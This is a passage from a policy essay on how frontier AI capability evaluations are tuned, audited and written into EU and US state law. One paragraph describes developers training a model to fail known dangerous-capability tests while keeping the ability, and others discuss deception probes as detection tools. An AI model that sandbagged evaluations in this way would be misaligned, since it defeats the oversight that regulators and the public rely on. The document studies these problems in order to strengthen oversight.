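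Governments also have a stake in the results. They may want AI investment, or want to use the models themselves, and a finding that a domestic company's product is dangerous can be politically awkward. Where access is voluntary, an institute also has to stay on good terms with the developers. Brundage and colleagues describe how outside assessors in general may soften their conclusions to avoid losing access to the next model.

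### Inventors and the small pool of experts

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside evaluation of frontier AI. They put Apollo Research at 15 to 20 staff in January 2026, so unless it has grown a lot since, the team of six at OpenAI is a large part of the organisation. Far fewer people are experts in any one method. Hitchcock, for example, co-wrote both the test of LLC samplers on networks with known answers and the later study of susceptibilities.

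The experts are often academics or non-profit researchers who helped invent the method. They can study open models in full and publish what they like, but usually have only public access to commercial models. They also have a stake in the method's success. The inventor of a deception probe gains a lot if the probe appears to work, but little if a company's model appears safe. This could lead the inventor to overestimate the probe's detection rate, which would make a finding of no deception look more reassuring than it is.

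If a field has enough other specialists, they can correct such errors. AISI researchers, for example, found an apparent threshold mistake in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work on deception probes. Inventors and advocates can also be candid, as Google DeepMind's team was about its disappointing results with SAEs. An audit can use an inventor's skill and limit the effect of their stake in the method if the inventor does the tuning and someone else sets the decision rule and interprets the result. Proficiency tests with hidden answers would then show whether the tuning worked.

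The usual conflict-of-interest rules work poorly in such a small field. Many experts own shares in AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of them would leave too few auditors. They propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and that everyone else involved disclose any shares they own. People who recently left a developer could do narrow technical work for an audit without leading it.

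In other industries, regulators often worry when an auditor gets more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client. An auditor that kept every client at or below 10% of its fees would need at least ten clients, which would be difficult if it worked only for the few companies at the frontier.

Professional certificates might help clients recognise competent auditors. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports interviews with 15 specialists, who broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management. They disagreed about how to apply these requirements and who should issue certificates. A general certificate would also be weak evidence that someone can tune a particular sampler or probe.

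### Evaluators with opposed interests

If no skilled evaluator is neutral, one option is to use two who want opposite answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's models. A competitor has the skill and resources to find faults, and a reason to look for them. But the two companies may also share an interest in making the industry look safe, and each knows that the other can retaliate.

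Independent organisations with different outlooks could also run the evaluations. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to admit several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

However, a reader can learn almost nothing about a model's true score from two opposed verdicts alone. If a developer and a critic each search the 20 set-ups for the result they prefer, the developer will find a pass and the critic a failure about 97% of the time, whether the true score is 44 or 50.

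The scores are much more informative. If the true score is 50, the two sides will report about 44.4 and 55.6 on average. If it is 44, they will report about 38.4 and 49.6. Both midpoints are close to the true score. This works only if both sides search equally hard. If the true score is 50 and the critic can try only one set-up, the midpoint falls to about 47, right at the limit. The method also fails if every set-up has the same fault, because the midpoint will reflect that fault too. Opposed evaluators therefore need similar access and budgets, and should publish every score they obtained. Before they start, they also have to agree on the settings that define the measurement, such as the token budget.

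### Payment and appointment

Groves and colleagues call an audit "third-party" only if the auditor has no contract with the company. If there is a contract, they call it "second-party". By this definition, many audits that developers describe as third-party are second-party, because even an evaluator who takes no fee usually has to sign a contract to get access.

The AI Evaluator Forum accepts such contracts but sets minimum conditions. Developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and payment must not depend on the findings. Large consultancies may find the rule on other business the hardest to meet, because they often advise technology companies or work with their products.

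Brundage and colleagues consider a ban on payment by result necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They list other possible sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry, but don't recommend a particular one. There is little evidence on how well these alternatives work. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate answers, since they would pay for the harm if an audit missed a danger. A levy of 0.1% on the $25 billion in revenue that Stein and colleagues used would pay for about 25 audits at the lowest estimated cost of AAL-2.

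Some of the Gujarat reforms would transfer to AI auditing more easily than others. A central fund could pay AI auditors as easily as it paid pollution auditors. Back-checks would take little work where a second team can regrade stored transcripts, but much more where it has to repeat long runs. Paying auditors for accuracy requires a known answer, so it would work mainly for tests on reference models. Random assignment requires several qualified auditors for each method. If only one or two groups can run a measurement well, whoever appoints the auditor has little choice, and the developer will usually know in advance who it will be.

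## What laws and regulators can rest on these measurements

A law that depends on a tuned measurement needs to specify the test conditions as well as a threshold. Suppose a statute requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least 8 hours. A new model's measured time horizon is 2 hours when the evaluator allows 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million, which is about the gap AISI found for the best models on its hacking exercises. The developer could then report that the statute doesn't apply and a critic could report that it does, both truthfully.

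### Completing an 8-hour rule

If the horizon grows as a power of the token budget, this model reaches 8 hours at about 21 million tokens. A statute that set the budget at 20 million would exempt the model, because its measured horizon would be 7.7 hours. At 25 million, the horizon would be 8.9 hours and the statute would apply. Legislators would also have to specify the harness and the success rate. On the simplified curve used earlier to explain METR's treatment of cheating, a model with an 8-hour horizon at 80% success has a 32-hour horizon at 50%.

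These defining settings are political choices, because they decide which attackers the statute guards against.

The statute must also specify which party an uncertain estimate counts against. For example, the 95% confidence interval might run from half the estimate to double it.

| Who bears the doubt | The statute applies if | Lowest estimate that triggers it | Model measured at 14 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
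| The public | The whole interval is at or above 8 hours | 16 hours | Exempt |
| Neither side | The estimate is at or above 8 hours | 8 hours | Covered |
| The developer | Any of the interval is at or above 8 hours | 4 hours | Covered |

Going from 4 hours to 16 takes two doublings. AISI estimated that the doubling time for hacking tasks was 4.7 months with the small budget and perhaps 2.9 with the large one, so the choice in the first column changes when the statute starts to apply by about six to nine months. The interval covers only random error. A weak harness would lower the estimate without widening the interval, so the statute needs separate protection against poor elicitation.

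### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold based on training. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A developer can estimate this count before training starts, and the prompts and token budget used in testing don't affect it.

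However, the count is a crude guide to danger and becomes less useful over time. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a 2025 statement by the experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance for the most advanced models. They had assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the rules, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission can amend the threshold, and it can also classify a model by its measured capabilities, using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", which the article does not specify.

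Developers of these models must then test them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. These requirements can conflict, because a protocol takes time to standardise and the best techniques may change in the meantime. Until a European standard exists, developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, or propose another adequate method for the Commission to assess. The European Commission describes its code as voluntary.

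The European Commission (2025) published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July. Developers who sign it promise elicitation that is at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". At a minimum, elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could manage and how the model is expected to be used, for instance by including equivalent tools. The Code mentions test-time compute and fine-tuning as possible techniques but sets no budget. In the 8-hour example, a developer who used 2.5 million tokens would have to argue that no relevant attacker would use more.

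The Code also requires results to be reproducible, meaning that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer who reported the lowest of 20 scores could still meet this requirement. The glossary's examples of good practice include repeating a test under different conditions and with prompts of different strength, which would help to expose such selective reporting, but the developer can choose other practices.

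Developers define their own risk tiers under the Code. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. Developers must also add a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, and explain it in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act. The report must state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the case for releasing the model.

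The Code also normally requires outside evaluators to test the model. A developer can go without them if it finds nobody qualified after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip them for a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Poor elicitation of the new model would make this condition easier to meet, so the developer should test both models with equally thorough set-ups. The Code requires state-of-the-art testing and a wide enough safety margin here as well.

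Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to run its own tests. Under *Article 92* (Future of Life Institute), it may evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the details and entered into force on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand the model's parameters and any access that the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

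The regulation's chapter on evaluations covers access and the choice of experts. It sets no token budget, harness or error margin, so the Commission and its experts choose these settings case by case. A developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and its outside technical experts can inspect documents in the Commission's file. Those experts will have a strong incentive to look for badly chosen settings. But in urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

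### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 also uses a training compute threshold, 10²⁶ operations, to decide which models it covers. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the extent of any outside evaluators' involvement.

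SB 53 regulates disclosure, and the developer chooses both the threshold and the settings. A developer could comply by adopting the 8-hour rule with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and publishing the result of 2 hours. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Publishing the lowest of 20 scores as if it were the only one might violate this prohibition, but the developer could argue that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A prosecutor would need the records of the other 19 scores.

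New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, moved closer to California's model before it was final. The original version required developers to detail their testing procedures. The amended version instead requires a framework on how the developer handles thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York may add detail later, because the Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

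Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit every year, starting in 2028 for existing developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as the feature that sets the state apart from California and New York. The state's House of Representatives voted 110 to 0 for the bill, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mainly concerns compliance. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties and assesses its internal controls. Those duties include following the developer's own framework, so an auditor could confirm that the developer used 2.5 million tokens as promised without deciding whether this was enough. The Act does not require the auditor to repeat any test, but the auditor must describe the audit's methodology and the information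 reviewed. The developer must publish the report with appropriate redactions, so readers should be able to tell whether anyone reran a measurement.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. An opinion column in The Korea Times (2026) objects that no licence, registry or disciplinary board exists for such auditors. Politicians raised the same problem while the bill was in committee, and state senator John Curran said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor, according to the news publisher CNHI. Amendments then clarified who could do the work, but the industry group TechNet still complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That complaint is partly justified for tuned measurements, because established auditing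 standards give no guidance on whether a harness was good enough.

A bill in the New York State Senate would address part of this weakness. Under the bill, an outside verifier would report where a developer's framework needs more clarity or detail before anyone can assess compliance. The verifier could then object to a framework that promised to act at 8 hours without stating a token budget.

### Federal policy

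The federal government has a voluntary framework for testing AI models, but outsiders can't tell which tests it runs, what settings it uses or how a result affects a release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) traces the framework to an executive order of June 2026, which called for government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

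Three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. Such a regulator would face the problem in the 8-hour example directly, because its decision to block a model could depend on the settings it chose.

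| Rule | What it regulates | Who chooses the test settings |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, compute threshold | A number | Nobody, as it needs no test of the model |
| EU Code of Practice | A procedure | The developer, within general requirements |
| Commission evaluations | A procedure for official tests | The Commission and its experts |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | The developer, subject to any later rules |
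| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure and an audit procedure | The developer |
| Federal voluntary framework | Early access for testing | Not public |
| Bills in Congress | Official evaluation, with power to block release | Probably the new regulator |

### Fixed methods and state-of-the-art duties

A regulator could specify the whole test method, as chemists did for enzyme activity. Every developer would then use the same tasks, harness and budget, so their scores would be comparable. But a fixed method can make a threshold meaningless. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, none of the three newest models in the earlier example scored above 2.5 hours, so a rule with an 8-hour threshold would not have applied to them.

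Regular updates would help if they came often enough. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code suggested reviewing it regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow more than thirtyfold in two years. Legislators could instead put the settings in a technical annex that the regulator can change quickly, or define the budget as a sum of money, so the number of tokens rises as prices fall.

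Developers can also train a model to get the score they want on a fixed test. A developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards benefits from a low score, not the inflated one people usually worry about. It could train the model to refuse or fail the known tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact. Keeping the tasks private makes this harder.

A duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation avoids both problems because the required method changes as techniques improve, but a breach is hard to prove. Suppose a developer measures 6 hours in March and the Commission's experts measure 10 hours on the same model in June. The developer may have made too little effort, or the experts may have used a technique published in April. To justify a fine, the Commission would have to show what a competent team could have done in March.

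Published reports are of only limited help here. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported with the Code's requirements. It noted practices such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and scores based on five attempts. Such a comparison can show whether a developer used a technique, but not how well.

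The Code is similarly vague about access, since it doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose treating black-box access as best practice and grey-box access as the state of the art, and they expect these standards to change. With such guidance, developers would at least know what the regulator currently expects.

The Code's two minimum requirements are easier to enforce. For example, if a developer sells a coding agent that uses context compaction but tests the model without it, a regulator can see the mismatch without deciding what the state of the art is. To go beyond such checks, the regulator needs its own skilled staff. The Code's lead drafters endorsed a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people and called for faster hiring and higher pay.

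A regulator could also require every developer to run a fixed baseline test and then report the highest score it could get by any method. The baseline would allow comparisons between models, and a growing gap between the two scores would show that the baseline was out of date.

### Safety margins

A safety margin makes a rule apply before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. If that level is 8 hours, a rule with a fourfold margin would apply at 2 hours and cover the model in the example even with the small budget. A threefold margin would raise the threshold to about 2.7 hours, which is too high to cover the model on that budget.

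The margin should come from evidence about past errors. The Code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which a developer could establish by retesting old models with new methods. If the best score on retesting was usually twice the pre-release score, and once seven times as high, a twofold margin would cover the typical error. A sevenfold margin would cover the worst error so far, but it would also require safeguards for many models that don't need them.

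Multiplying a score doesn't help when the score is zero, as it would have been for completed attacks on The Last Ones with a budget of 10 million tokens. A rule based on completed steps would work better.

### Accredited laboratories

Accreditation would be one answer to the objection about Curran's neighbour. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records, then lists the tests it recognises the laboratory as competent to perform. The laboratory must show that it can carry out a standard method correctly or validate a method of its own. It must also evaluate the uncertainty of its results and monitor its performance, for example through proficiency tests.

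A laboratory that reports a pass or fail must also document its decision rule, which is how it accounts for uncertainty. The 8-hour statute will lack such a rule until somebody decides whom an uncertain result should count against. A legislature could set the rule itself to keep laboratories from competing for clients by offering lenient ones.

But accreditation certifies that a laboratory is competent at a defined method, so the method has to be defined first. A laboratory could seek accreditation for measuring an 80% time horizon with a named set of tasks, a named harness and 50 million tokens. It could not easily do so for finding the best performance anyone could get from a model, because no document defines when that search is complete. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that auditing needs meaningful standards for judging companies. They also want auditors to define their own metrics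 and adjust the scope when problems emerge, which is hard to combine with a narrow list of accredited tests.

A search procedure might be a workable compromise. For example, the laboratory could double the budget until the score levels off, try a set list of harnesses and then fine-tune the model. It could validate this procedure on reference models with hidden skills and report how often it recovered those skills. The certificate would need to expire quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when these no longer hold.

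### One guarantee, different behaviour

Even a mathematically proven number can leave out what a regulator cares about. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record in its training data. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record. The procedure satisfies the guarantee if, for every set S of possible results,

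P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, including someone's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Developers usually meet the guarantee by limiting each training example's influence and adding random noise. Many combinations of noise, batch size and number of training steps give the same ε and δ.

Researchers fine-tuned language models with different combinations of training settings that met the same privacy guarantee, then measured how much training data the models had memorised. The amounts differed significantly, an effect known as empirical privacy variance. This is consistent with the guarantee, which sets only an upper limit on leakage, so two models can meet it and still leak different amounts.

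A law that fixed only ε and δ would treat these models as equally private. Developers usually tune for the settings that give the most useful model within the guarantee, and the researchers found that this often leads to more memorisation. A regulator concerned about memorised medical records should therefore require the guarantee and also test for memorisation. Capability thresholds have less protection, because no proof backs an 8-hour measurement.

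### Which measurements could carry a threshold

The measurements differ in whether a positive result could justify extra duties, and whether a negative result could justify lifting them.

| Measurement | Could a positive result add duties now? | Could a negative result lift duties by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, as current laws allow, though small models may still be dangerous |
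| Success on a defined task that a program can check | Yes | No |
| Time horizon | Yes, if the rule fixes the settings and who bears the doubt | No |
| Attack success rate | Yes, if people confirm the harmful answers | No |
| Deception probe | No, but it could justify an investigation | No |
| SAE feature search | No, but it could justify an investigation | No |
| LLC estimate | No | No |

Capability tests can show that a model has reached a threshold, but not that it falls short of one, because their scores are lower bounds. A rule that relies on them still has to define the task carefully. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which would be ample evidence under a rule about attackers who already have a foothold in a network. The same result would be inconclusive under a rule about attackers starting from outside, because of AISI's configuration error.

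An 8-hour threshold is within the range METR considers measurable, since METR warns that estimates are unreliable only from 16 hours up. But the confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ran from 5 to 40 hours, even with a single method of handling cheating. If regulators resolved such uncertainty in the developer's favor, a model with an estimated horizon of 11 hours would be exempt from an 8-hour rule.

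Probes are further from legal use because what they measure depends on their training data, so a law that relied on them would have to specify which kind of deception it covered. SAE searches and LLC estimates have no agreed settings for large models. Investigators can still use all three to decide where to look, and a regulator could require developers to report the results without penalizing any particular value.

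A full version of the 8-hour rule might require extra safeguards if an evaluator measures an 80% horizon of at least 4 hours. The evaluator could use up to 50 million tokens per task and any harness that the model's users could obtain. Setting the threshold at 4 hours instead of 8 would make uncertainty in the measurement count against the developer. A critic who tried enough set-ups could reach 4 hours by luck, so the rule should also require a second team to confirm the result on new tasks.
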